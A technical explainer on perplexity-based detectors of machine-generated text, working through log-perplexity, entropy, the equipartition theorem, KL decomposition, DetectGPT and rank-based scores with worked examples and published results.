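# Detecting machine-generated text by perplexity: when the auto-regressive assumption holds

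## How a language model scores a text

A perplexity detector is a program that measures how predictable a text is to a language model and uses this to judge whether a person or a machine wrote it. It collects the probability that the model gives to each successive word or part of a word, and combines these probabilities into one number, the perplexity. The detector treats a low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. Its obvious users are teachers who check essays and programmers who review code of unknown origin. Part of its appeal is that it needs no training of its own. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) argues that detectors trained on labelled examples tend to overfit to the topics in those examples and need retraining for every new generator.

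Researchers who recommend perplexity often say that it works as long as text generators are auto-regressive, meaning they write one piece at a time from left to right. Judging that condition requires knowing what perplexity measures.

### Next-token distributions

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. In English most tokens are roughly whole words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show a 12-word German sentence that splits into 27 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In their illustration, after "So long and thanks for", the probability of "all" is 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

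To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the next distribution gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Models that generate text this way are auto-regressive, and Jurafsky and Martin call them the most common language models today.

The program can adjust the distribution before drawing a token, and the rule it follows is called the decoding setting. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) defines the usual settings exactly. Temperature $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. $T = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, $T = 0.5$ raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and lowers "that" from 0.08 to 0.02, and as $T$ approaches 0 the program always takes the most likely token (greedy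 decoding). Top-k keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, so $k = 2$ leaves a choice between "all" and "the". Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach $p$. With $p = 0.75$ that set is again "all" and "the", but it grows when the probability is spread over many tokens and shrinks when one token has most of it.

### From probabilities to perplexity

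A detector uses the same model without drawing anything. The text already exists, and at each position the detector looks up the probability of the token that actually stands there. The chain rule of probability combines these into a probability for the whole text $x$ of $n$ tokens:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before position $i$. The chain rule is an identity. It holds for any probability distribution over sequences and assumes nothing about the order in which an author put the words down, so a left-to-right model can score an essay whose author wrote the last paragraph first.

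The product shrinks as the text gets longer, which would make every long text look improbable. Detectors therefore take logarithms and average over the tokens. The result is the log-perplexity, and its exponential is the perplexity:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-perplexity}}$$

Some papers report the average log-probability instead. That is the log-perplexity with the sign reversed, and it ranks texts in the same way.

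For a worked case, take four tokens of Python from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, a study of perplexity on computer code. The model CodeLlama has the first line of a function and a one-line description of its purpose as context, and gives these probabilities to the start of the function's body:

| Token | Probability | Negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| indentation | 0.20 | 1.61 |
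| return | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| tf | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| .train | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The four values in the last column average about 0.70, so the perplexity is $e^{0.70}$, or about 2.0. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty was the same as if every token had been one of two equally likely options.

The indentation and "return" at the beginning account for 99% of that uncertainty, because the model has little context to predict from until the kind of statement is clear. If the code continued for another 36 tokens, each with probability 0.95, the log-perplexity would fall to 0.12 and the perplexity to 1.12, with the opening unchanged. A short machine text can therefore look as unpredictable as a human one simply because it is short. Xu and colleagues give this as a reason why perplexity does poorly on small programs.

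Detectors also use two relatives of perplexity. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before it sees the next token:

$$H_i = -\sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{<i}) \log p(w \mid x_{<i})$$

The sum runs over every candidate token $w$, so the entropy does not depend on which token the author chose. After "So long and thanks for", the entropy is 1.21. Adding "all" lowers it to about 0.71, because "the" is then clearly the most likely next token. Low entropy means the context leaves few plausible continuations, whether the writer is a person or a machine.

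Log-rank is the logarithm of a token's rank when the model's candidates are ordered from most to least probable. The model's first choice has rank 1 and log-rank 0, while "your", the third choice above, has a log-rank of $\log 3$, or 1.10. A detector averages these values over the text. Rank discards the size of the probabilities, which can matter. A token with a probability of only 0.20 still ranks fourth at worst, because at most three others can be more probable.

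### The generator and the scorer

The generator is the model that produced the text under test, and the scorer is the model whose next-token probabilities the detector reads. The two may be the same model or different ones. Mitchell and colleagues mostly score a text with the model suspected of generating it, which requires access to that model's probabilities. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, instead use one small scorer for every text and make no assumption about which model wrote it.

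Even when a detector scores a text with the same model that generated it, the probabilities it computes may differ from those used to generate the text. The generator usually worked from a prompt that the detector never sees, and the decoding settings may have changed each distribution before a token was sampled. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush raised the hidden prompt as a possible limitation in *GLTR* (2019).

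Perplexity values from different scorers are hard to compare because the scorers split text into tokens differently and have different training data. Perplexity also varies with the kind of text. Dubois and colleagues report an average of 14.3 for human texts from 11 domains, while *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) reports 43.0 for human-written abstracts, so a cut-off that suits one collection would not work on the other.

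### What "zero-shot" leaves out

Papers describe most perplexity detectors as zero-shot, a term Mitchell and colleagues use for detection without any human or machine samples to learn from. Computing the score requires no samples, but classifying a text does, because somebody has to decide how low a perplexity marks it as machine-generated. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) therefore defines zero-shot detection as involving no training "other than calibrating a threshold".

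That exception can be large. The survey *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020) describes a rule that labels a text as machine-written if its likelihood is closer to the average for machine texts than to the average for human texts. Computing those averages requires labelled samples of both. La Cava and Tagarelli also call their detector zero-shot, although it fits probability curves to the perplexities of known human and machine texts in each domain. A less demanding option is to collect only human texts and set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags, say, 1% of them.

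### Measuring a detector

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags, and its true positive rate is the share of machine texts it correctly flags. A looser threshold raises both. The AUROC, which some papers shorten to AUC, is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. *Glimpse* (2024) describes it as the chance that a random machine text gets a more machine-like score than a random human text. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1.0. A value near 0 also means good separation, but with human texts getting the more machine-like scores.

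A detector can have a high AUROC and still be nearly useless in a classroom. Suppose it scores 100 human and 100 machine texts by how predictable they are. Five of the human texts are very predictable legal boilerplate. Ten machine texts are even more predictable, and the other 90 fall between the boilerplate and the remaining 95 human texts. The machine text has the more machine-like score in $10 \times 100 + 90 \times 95 = 9{,}550$ of the 10,000 possible machine-human pairs, so the AUROC is 0.955. If the detector may falsely flag at most one of the 100 human texts, the threshold has to exclude at least four of the five boilerplate texts. That also excludes the 90 less predictable machine texts, so the detector catches 10% of the machine texts.

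Real detectors show the same gap. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) tested Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector that also uses next-token probabilities, on human texts that a language model had rewritten. Its AUROC was 0.874, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 30.8% of the rewritten texts. On text that models had written from scratch, the figures were 0.990 and 91.2%. Tufts and colleagues cite a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught fewer than 20% of machine-generated texts at the same false positive rate.

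*Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) notes that AUROC gives equal weight to the whole ROC curve, including parts where the detector flags far more innocent writers than anyone would tolerate. Average accuracy can also hide a useful detector. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) describes a hypothetical detector that identifies 1% of machine texts with certainty and guesses on the rest. Its average accuracy is the same as that of a detector that is right 50.5% of the time on every text, but only the first produces evidence worth acting on.

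### The premise and the stronger claim

The basic tools date from 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, describes a baseline that puts a threshold on the total probability GPT-2 gives a text. This baseline recognised the model's own top-k output with 83% to 85% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A simple classifier trained on word and word-pair frequencies did better. The average log-probability per token became the standard zero-shot baseline. GLTR, from Gehrmann and colleagues, colours each token for human readers by its rank among the scorer's candidates: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. With the colours, 35 students told real passages from generated ones with 72% accuracy, up from 54% without them.

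All of these tools rest on the premise that machine text is more predictable than human text. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) used small models of the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families to score answers from ChatGPT and Mistral-7B, found lower perplexity than in human answers, and obtained an AUROC of about 0.91 from that difference. But the premise is an observation about particular generators. Gehrmann and colleagues mention a 2008 study with the opposite entropy findings, and they attribute the reversal to better language models.

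The stronger claim is that the premise holds because of how generators write. La Cava and Tagarelli argue that a model which samples one token at a time keeps neighbouring sentences consistent but does not plan the text as a whole. Their detector shuffles a text's sentences and measures how the perplexity changes. Xu and colleagues conclude that perplexity will stay useful "provided that LLMs are based on the auto-regressive generation mechanism".

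GLTR attributes the difference between human and machine text to biased sampling. Its core assumption is that generators favour the likeliest tokens, through low temperature, top-k and similar settings, because the output reads better that way. The scoring model did not have to read from left to right. Token ranks from BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, separated human from machine articles almost as well (AUC 0.85) as ranks from GPT-2 (AUC 0.87). The test used only 50 articles from each of six sources, so the evidence is limited.

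The stronger claim also has a logical gap. The score is computed from the finished text, so the order of writing can affect it only through the tokens the text contains. An auto-regressive generator at a high temperature will pick improbable tokens. A scorer whose probabilities differ from the generator's may assign low probabilities to ordinary machine prose. A standard licence notice is predictable no matter who typed it. A diffusion language model, which fills in masked or noisy text at many positions at once, could in principle produce exactly the tokens that a left-to-right scorer rates as most probable.

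## What a model's own text looks like to that model

The main theorem behind perplexity detection concerns a model scoring its own text. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) proved that as such a text gets longer, its log-perplexity approaches the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions. They offer this as a rigorous foundation for detectors that look for low perplexity. The theorem is correct, but it supports a different test from the one most of those detectors run.

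### The equipartition theorem

Take a model, a fixed prompt and a text of $n$ tokens. Let $l$ be the text's log-perplexity, the average surprise (negative log-probability) of its tokens, and let $h$ be the average of the entropies $H_i$ along the text:

$$h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i$$

If the model generated the text by sampling from its next-token distributions, then for every $\epsilon > 0$

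$$\Pr(|l - h| > \epsilon) \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

Mudireddy and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, so the unit is the bit. One bit is about 0.69 nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

The simplest case is a model with only two tokens, *a* and *b*, which always assigns probability 0.9 to *a* and 0.1 to *b*. The surprise is 0.152 bits at an *a* and 3.322 bits at a *b*, so the entropy is $0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 = 0.469$ bits per token. A sample of 1,000 tokens from this model will contain roughly 900 *a*'s, and its log-perplexity will be close to 0.469.

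Information theorists have long known this result, the asymptotic equipartition property, for independent draws. In a language model, each token changes the distributions that follow, so the draws are dependent. The classical version for dependent sequences requires a stationary and ergodic source, roughly one whose statistics stay the same over time and can be measured from any single long sample. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) argues that language models fail this requirement. Mudireddy and colleagues avoid the requirement by comparing the log-perplexity $l$ with $h$, the entropy along the same text. $h$ can therefore differ from one text to the next, and when a sample drifts into repetition, $l$ and $h$ are both low.

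### Why it holds

Let $d_i$ be the surprise at position $i$ minus the entropy $H_i$. Entropy is the expected surprise, so $d_i$ has mean zero given everything before position $i$. This is true whatever the earlier differences were, which makes the differences at any two positions uncorrelated even though the tokens depend on each other. The variance of their sum is then just the sum of their variances. If no surprise exceeds $L$ bits, the average of the $d_i$, which equals $l - h$, has a variance of at most $L^2/n$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity strays far from its mean, gives

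$$\Pr(|l - h| > \epsilon) \le \frac{L^2}{n\epsilon^2}$$

and the right-hand side goes to zero.

The limit $L$ exists as long as every token the model can produce has a probability above some floor. Mudireddy and colleagues suggest $10^{-10}$, which makes $L$ about 33 bits. It then takes about 441,000 tokens for the inequality to guarantee that $l$ and $h$ are within half a bit of each other 99% of the time. So the proof establishes convergence, but it doesn't show that a student essay is long enough for $l$ and $h$ to be close.

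They also propose a bound that adapts to the text. Let $\lambda_i$ be the standard deviation of the surprise at position $i$, and let $\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$. Then, for any $\alpha > 0$,

$$\Pr(|l - h| > \alpha\lambda) \le \frac{1}{\alpha^2}$$

At most one text in nine should therefore fall more than $3\lambda$ from its entropy. In the two-token model, $\lambda$ is 0.095 bits for 100 tokens and 0.030 bits for 1,000 tokens.

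The informal derivation of this bound treats the tokens as independent draws from the distributions along the observed text. That works for the two-token model but fails in general. A counterexample is a model that uses the 0.9/0.1 distribution until the sum of its $d_i$ is more than three standard deviations from zero, and then has only one possible next token. The sum will eventually reach that point, and afterwards neither the sum nor its standard deviation changes, so nearly every sufficiently long text from this model ends up outside $3\lambda$. The convergence theorem still holds, because $l - h$ still shrinks as the text grows. Real models don't behave this way, but the bound is better used as a rule of thumb than as a guarantee.

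### The typical set

Mudireddy and colleagues define a model's typical set as all texts for which $l$ and $h$ differ by less than some small $\epsilon$. Nearly all long samples from the model fall into this set, although it contains only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. In the two-token model, only about $2^{44}$ of the $2^{100}$ possible 100-token texts contain exactly ten *b*'s. They prove that, for real models, the fraction shrinks exponentially with length if the model's entropy stays below the maximum that grammar would allow.

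The most probable text is usually not typical. In the two-token model it consists only of *a*'s and has a log-perplexity of 0.152 bits, far below the typical 0.469. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, explain this with 20 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most likely sequence is twenty heads, but its probability is only 0.08%. The many sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads have a combined probability of 53%.

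To check the theorem, Mudireddy and colleagues generated texts of 512 tokens with GPT-2 and of up to 10,240 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B. At each step they sampled from the 100 most likely tokens, with probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, and they used the same rescaled probabilities for scoring. In the examples they published, the log-perplexity consistently stayed within $2\lambda$ of the entropy, even where very long texts became repetitive or ungrammatical. When they used Llama to score an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by ChatGPT o1 Pro, both had log-perplexities several $\lambda$ above the entropy. They plotted only a few texts, selected from several hundred runs, and reported no error rates.

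### What the theorem requires

The theorem applies to a detector only under these conditions:

- The scorer is the model that generated the text. The ChatGPT text was machine-written, but it was no more typical for Llama than the magazine article was.
- The scorer has the same prompt. Without it, a detector is in effect using a different model.
- The scorer uses the distributions that the generator sampled from. Top-100 sampling did no harm in the experiments because the scorer applied the same cut. If the two-token model generated at temperature 0.5 and the detector scored at temperature 1, the log-perplexity would be about 0.19 bits instead of 0.469.
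- The text is long enough for the averages to settle.

A teacher with a suspicious essay usually knows neither the model nor the prompt nor the decoding settings.

### Human text can be more predictable

The theorem does not limit the perplexity of human text. Under the two-token model, text from a person who uses *a* and *b* in a ratio of 70 to 30 averages 1.10 bits per token, well above the 0.469 of the model's own text. Text from a person who uses *a* 98% of the time averages only 0.215 bits, so a detector that flags low perplexity would flag it before the model's own output.

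The theorem supports a two-sided test, which attributes a text to the model only if $l$ is close to $h$. With a tolerance of $3\lambda$ and 1,000 tokens, the test attributes neither person's text to the model. With only 100 tokens, the second person's text is $2.7\lambda$ below the entropy, so the test would wrongly attribute it to the model.

The same problem occurs in real text from famous books. For an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, Llama's average entropy was only 0.11 bits, and the log-perplexity was several $\lambda$ below that. The log-perplexity of an excerpt from *The Great Gatsby* was also below its entropy. Mudireddy and colleagues conclude that Llama had memorised both passages. But the detection rule they suggest has only an upper limit, $h + 3\lambda$, so it would attribute *Alice in Wonderland* to Llama unless a lower limit were added.

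Ordinary human text can also have lower perplexity than a model's own text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) gave base models (those without instruction tuning) the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia articles, stories and programs. They compared each model's entropy on its own continuations with its log-perplexity on the human ones. Across four model families, with up to 72 billion parameters, the models' own text had much higher perplexity than the human text, and the gap grew as the text went on.

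Cao and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up when a model reads its own output. An unusual token creates a context unlike the training data, which makes the model less certain about the next token. Larger models were hardly better on prose. Generating text one token at a time therefore tends to raise its perplexity. Truncated sampling and instruction tuning lower it, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy.

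The direction of the difference in perplexity varies between experiments. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) also sampled at temperature 1, and average log-probability alone separated stories by Llama 3 8B from human stories with an AUROC of 0.99, which suggests that the machine's stories had lower perplexity. Their texts had 300 tokens, while Cao and colleagues followed theirs for up to 1,024, so length may explain part of the difference.

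### When another model does the scoring

If the generator has the distribution $p$ and the scorer has the distribution $q$, the expected log-perplexity is the cross-entropy of the two, which splits into two parts:

$$H(p, q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log_2 \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the generator's own uncertainty, and it remains even with a perfect scorer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, is the extra surprise from scoring with $q$ instead of $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same. For a whole text, both terms are averages over the contexts the generator produces.

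The same formula covers human writing, with a human distribution $r$ in place of $p$. In the two-token example, where $q$ is 0.9/0.1, the values in bits are:

| Writer | Entropy | Divergence from scorer | Expected log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself (90/10) | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Human (70/30) | 0.881 | 0.222 | 1.103 |
| Human (98/2) | 0.141 | 0.074 | 0.215 |

The 98/2 writer differs from the scorer, but is so regular that the low entropy outweighs the divergence. For machine text to have the lower perplexity on average, the requirement is

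$$H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) < H(r) + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, q)$$

When a detector scores text from a generator $p$ with a stand-in model $q$, the expected log-perplexity per token is $H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, where both terms are per-token averages. Detection requires a small $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, but that alone is not enough, because the total must also be lower than the corresponding total for human text. Setting the generator to write with more variety raises $H(p)$, which can close that gap. The gap can also disappear when the human text is very predictable, as in a licence notice, where the human entropy and KL terms are both close to zero.

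*Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) analyses the best possible test for machine-generated text when tokens are independent. At a fixed false positive rate, the share of machine texts the test misses falls roughly as $e^{-nD}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $D$ is the divergence of human text from the model, in nats. As a model gets better at predicting human text, $D$ shrinks, so detection requires longer texts.

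### Guarantees for texts of finite length

Radvand and colleagues turned the comparison of $l$ and $h$ into a test with explicit error bounds. It attributes a text to model A if the two averages under A differ by at most a tolerance $t$. The proof again uses the fact that each $d_i$ has mean zero given the past, but with a sharper inequality, so the bounds fall exponentially with the length of the text.

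The bound on missed machine texts requires no assumption about other writers, but the bound on false accusations covers only writers whose expected log-perplexity under A differs from A's entropy, along the same text, by more than some minimum. Nobody can confirm from the text alone that a writer meets this condition. The condition fails for boilerplate, where both quantities are close to zero, and it can fail for a writer who is clearly different from the model. Suppose a model gives three words the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and a person uses the first two equally often and never the third. The divergence is half a bit per token, but the person's expected log-perplexity is 1.5 bits, exactly the model's entropy. The test cannot distinguish the person from the model however long the text is, although counting uses of the third word soon would.

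The amount of text required depends heavily on which bound is used. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a tolerance of half a nat, the main theorem requires about 390,000 tokens to keep the rate of missed texts below 1%. In an appendix, Radvand and colleagues limit the effect of rare tokens by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, with a correction that keeps the expected score of A's own text equal to its entropy. If other writers are still at least one nat per token away after this change, 506 tokens are enough to keep both error rates at or below 1%, and 726 are enough for 0.1%. If the distance is only half a nat, keeping both rates at or below 1% takes about 2,000 tokens.

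In their experiments, much shorter texts were enough. Three models continued the first 30 tokens of news articles, Wikipedia passages and stories, and performance mostly levelled off within 30 to 150 tokens. Subtracting the entropy sometimes made a large difference. At a false positive rate of at most 1%, average log-probability detected 1% of the Wikipedia continuations by the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen, while log-perplexity minus entropy detected 72%. On Llama 3's stories, plain log-probability did better, detecting 100% against 90%. Because every text began with human-written tokens, these experiments used a one-sided version that rejects only texts whose log-perplexity is too high, so they do not show how well the lower limit protects very predictable human writers.

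These guarantees apply only to unedited text. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) calculated how much editing makes detection impossible, with the simplifying assumption that each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. In the two-token example, an editor who replaces 22% of the model's tokens with *b* produces the 70/30 mix of the first human writer, and no test can then distinguish the two. To match the 98/2 writer, the editor would have to replace 80% of the tokens with *a*.

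### Where the auto-regressive assumption enters

Mudireddy et al. and Radvand et al. both note that the chain rule does not require text to be generated sequentially. The proof of the equipartition theorem does not require this either. If a generator filled in its text in random order, the text's log-perplexity would still converge to the average entropy, provided that both were computed from the generator's own left-to-right conditional probabilities.

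A sequential generator writes by computing the probability of each token given the ones before it, so a detector with access to the model can read these probabilities directly. For a generator that works in another order, the same probabilities exist but are generally hard to obtain. The probability of the third token given the first two, for example, involves a sum over every possible way to complete the text.

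Sequential generation helps even when a provider hides the probabilities, because a detector can estimate them by sampling the next token many times after each prefix and counting the results. Radvand and colleagues tried this with 1,000 draws per position. At a false positive rate of at most 1%, the method detected 99% of Llama 3's stories, compared with 100% using exact probabilities. For Qwen's Wikipedia continuations, it detected 24%, compared with 52% using exact probabilities.

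When text is generated auto-regressively, a detector can feasibly match its scorer exactly to the generator, which makes $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ zero. To do this, it must be able to query the same model with the same prompt and settings.

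## DetectGPT: testing a text with the model suspected of writing it

A detector that can run the suspected model can use it to score both a text and altered versions of that text. Mitchell and colleagues used this in DetectGPT, which they released in January 2023. They hypothesized that a model's own text lies near a local peak of that model's probability, so almost any small change makes the text less probable. Changes to human text should lower its probability less, and some should raise it.

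### Rewriting and rescoring

DetectGPT scores a text $x$ in five steps:

1. It masks about 15% of the words, in spans of two.
2. T5, a model trained to fill in missing spans, writes new words into the gaps. Repeating this gives $N$ altered versions $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_N$, typically 100.
3. The suspected model computes the log-probability of the original and of every altered version.
4. The detector subtracts the average for the altered versions from the value for the original.
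5. It divides this difference by the standard deviation $s$ of the altered versions' log-probabilities.

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(\tilde{x}_j), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{d(x)}{s}$$

A high score counts as evidence that the model wrote the text. Suppose a model wrote 100 tokens about medieval drainage law and a person wrote 100 tokens about a football match, and the detector makes four altered versions of each:

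| | Machine text on drainage | Human text on football |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −310 | −280 |
| Altered versions | −322, −330, −318, −326 | −279, −287, −275, −283 |
| Average of altered versions | −324 | −281 |
| Difference $d$ | 14 | 1 |
| Standard deviation $s$ | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Score | 2.7 | 0.2 |

The log-perplexities are 3.10 and 2.80, so a plain perplexity detector would rank the human text as more machine-like. DetectGPT ranks the two texts correctly. Most of the rare legal vocabulary remains in the altered versions, so it lowers their log-probability about as much as the original's, and the subtraction removes most of its effect. Dividing by $s$ corrects for texts in which any edit changes the log-probability a lot.

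### What the difference measures

The link to curvature comes from calculus. Let $f$ be a smooth function of a vector $x$, and let $H_f$ be the matrix of its second derivatives. Take a small step $hz$, where $z$ is a random direction whose components have mean zero, variance one and no correlation. Then

$$f(x + hz) \approx f(x) + h\, z^\top \nabla f(x) + \frac{h^2}{2}\, z^\top H_f\, z$$

Averaged over many steps, the middle term vanishes, because steps in opposite directions cancel. The average of $z^\top H_f z$ is the trace of $H_f$, the total curvature over all directions, which gives

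$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(x + hz)] \approx -\frac{h^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H_f)$$

A large positive difference therefore means negative curvature, as at the top of a hill. If $f$ is $\log p$ and the small steps are T5's rewrites, the left-hand side is $d(x)$.

For text, this is only an analogy, because words are discrete and a T5 rewrite has no opposite rewrite to cancel it. If T5's replacement words have lower probability under the scorer, $d$ is positive even when the original text is not at a peak.

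The subtraction removes noise from the words that stay the same, but a rough calculation suggests that it can't create a gap between human and machine text when the model finds both equally predictable. Suppose that replacing one token did not affect the probabilities of later ones. Let $p$ be the model that writes the machine text and scores both texts, $r$ the human writer and $t$ the distribution of T5's replacements. Each replaced token then adds $H(t,p) - H(p)$ to the expected difference for a machine text and $H(t,p) - H(r,p)$ for a human text. If T5's replacements are about equally surprising to $p$ in both texts, the gap between them is $H(r,p) - H(p)$, the same gap that plain log-perplexity relies on.

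Memorised text would also remain a problem. Almost any change to a passage that a model has memorised makes the passage much less probable, so the opening of *Alice in Wonderland* should get a high DetectGPT score.

### Tests on open models

Mitchell and colleagues ran their main tests on five open models, from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. They prompted each model with the first 30 tokens of human-written documents and used the original documents as the human texts. The documents were news articles from the XSum dataset, Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD and Reddit stories from WritingPrompts. Experiments used between 150 and 500 texts. The models mostly sampled at temperature 1, and further runs used top-k ($k = 40$) and top-p ($p = 0.96$) sampling.

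The best-known result is for news articles by GPT-NeoX, on which DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method. Stanford HAI's news article *Human Writer or AI?* reported that DetectGPT classified texts correctly 95% of the time with this model, which is presumably a misreading of the AUROC as accuracy.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples matched or outperformed DetectGPT on text that resembled their training data, but they failed on German news, where DetectGPT still worked.

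DetectGPT is slow because each text requires $N$ rewrites by T5 and $N + 1$ evaluations by the suspected model. *DetectLLM* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) measured the time per text with 50 rewrites. With GPT-2 as the scorer, DetectGPT took 8.07 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for plain log-probability. With GPT-NeoX, the times were 35.56 and 0.60 seconds.

### Scoring with the wrong model

To test how much detection depends on scoring a text with the model that wrote it, Mitchell and colleagues generated texts with GPT-J, GPT-Neo and GPT-2, and scored each model's texts with all three. They averaged the AUROC for each of the nine combinations over the news, Wikipedia and story datasets. Detection worked best when a model scored its own text. On average, GPT-Neo and GPT-2 were better scorers than GPT-J, although GPT-J is the largest of the three. *Efficient Detection of LLM-generated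 Texts with a Bayesian Surrogate Model* (Miao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 15 model queries per text. Again, detection worked best when a model scored its own text, and GPT-Neo was the best scorer overall.

The choice of stand-in model also matters. *Smaller Language Models are Better* (2023) extended the comparison to more models and found that small ones were the best general-purpose scorers. On ChatGPT text, OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, reached an AUC of 0.81, while GPT-J, with 6 billion, reached only 0.45. It was not critical for the scorer to share the generator's training data or be similar in size.

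A mismatch between scorer and generator also hurts detection much more for some generators than for others. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) measured this effect on news articles for Fast-DetectGPT, a faster successor to DetectGPT. When GPT-2 Large replaced the true generator as scorer, the AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.62 for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 0.99 to 0.97 for Llama-3-8B. Someone who doesn't know which model generated a text can't tell in advance how large the drop will be.

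### Using ranks: LRR and NPR

Su and colleagues proposed two scores that use token ranks. The first, the log-likelihood log-rank ratio (LRR), requires no rewriting. With $r(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ for the rank of token $i$, it is

$$\text{LRR} = -\frac{\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{\sum_{i} \log r(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

LRR is usually higher for machine text. Suppose that at each of four positions the model gives its first choice a probability of 0.44 and its third choice 0.15. A text with three first choices and one third choice has a total surprise of 4.36 and a total log-rank of 1.10, so its LRR is 4.0. A text with two of each has an LRR of $5.44 / 2.20 = 2.5$, because its total log-rank is twice as high but its total surprise is only a quarter higher. If every token is the model's first choice, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined.

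The second score, normalised perturbed log-rank (NPR), keeps DetectGPT's rewrites but compares average log-ranks, and takes a ratio where DetectGPT takes a difference:

$$\text{NPR} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log r(\tilde{x}_j)}{\log r(x)}$$

Here $\log r(x)$ is the average log-rank over the text. If rewriting raises it from 0.8 to 1.2, the NPR is 1.5. Su and colleagues expected rewriting to raise the log-rank of human text as well, but by less.

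They tested both scores on seven models with up to 20 billion parameters, using 300 pairs of human and machine texts per experiment and 50 rewrites per text. Each model scored its own output. The first three columns below give the AUROC averaged over the seven models, and the last gives the result for LLaMA-13B alone:

| Score | News | Wikipedia | Stories | LLaMA-13B on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
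| Log-probability | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Log-rank | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| LRR | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| DetectGPT | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| NPR | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

NPR beat DetectGPT in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a small margin. On Wikipedia and stories, NPR needed only about 10 rewrites to match the AUROC that DetectGPT reached with about 100. LRR did better than both rewriting methods on Wikipedia and took 0.12 seconds per text when GPT-2 was the scorer.

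The quality of the rewrites matters more than their number. Averaged over six of the models, DetectGPT reached 0.87 with 10 rewrites by T5-3B, but only 0.85 with 100 rewrites by the smaller T5-large. DetectGPT therefore partly measures a property of T5. The generator's sampling temperature also matters, since plain log-probability outperforms both rewriting methods at low temperatures.

### A model that fails to recognise its own text

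In the last column of the table, the scorer matches the generator and the detector still fails. Plain log-probability gets an AUROC of 0.43, below chance, so human Wikipedia paragraphs were usually more predictable to LLaMA-13B than its own continuations. Cao, Valiant and Liang later measured the same reversal in other base models. Wikipedia is also a common source of training data, so the model may have seen some of the human paragraphs during training. DetectGPT's subtraction barely helped here, as expected from the rough calculation above, though on news it raised LLaMA-13B's AUROC from 0.57 to 0.74.

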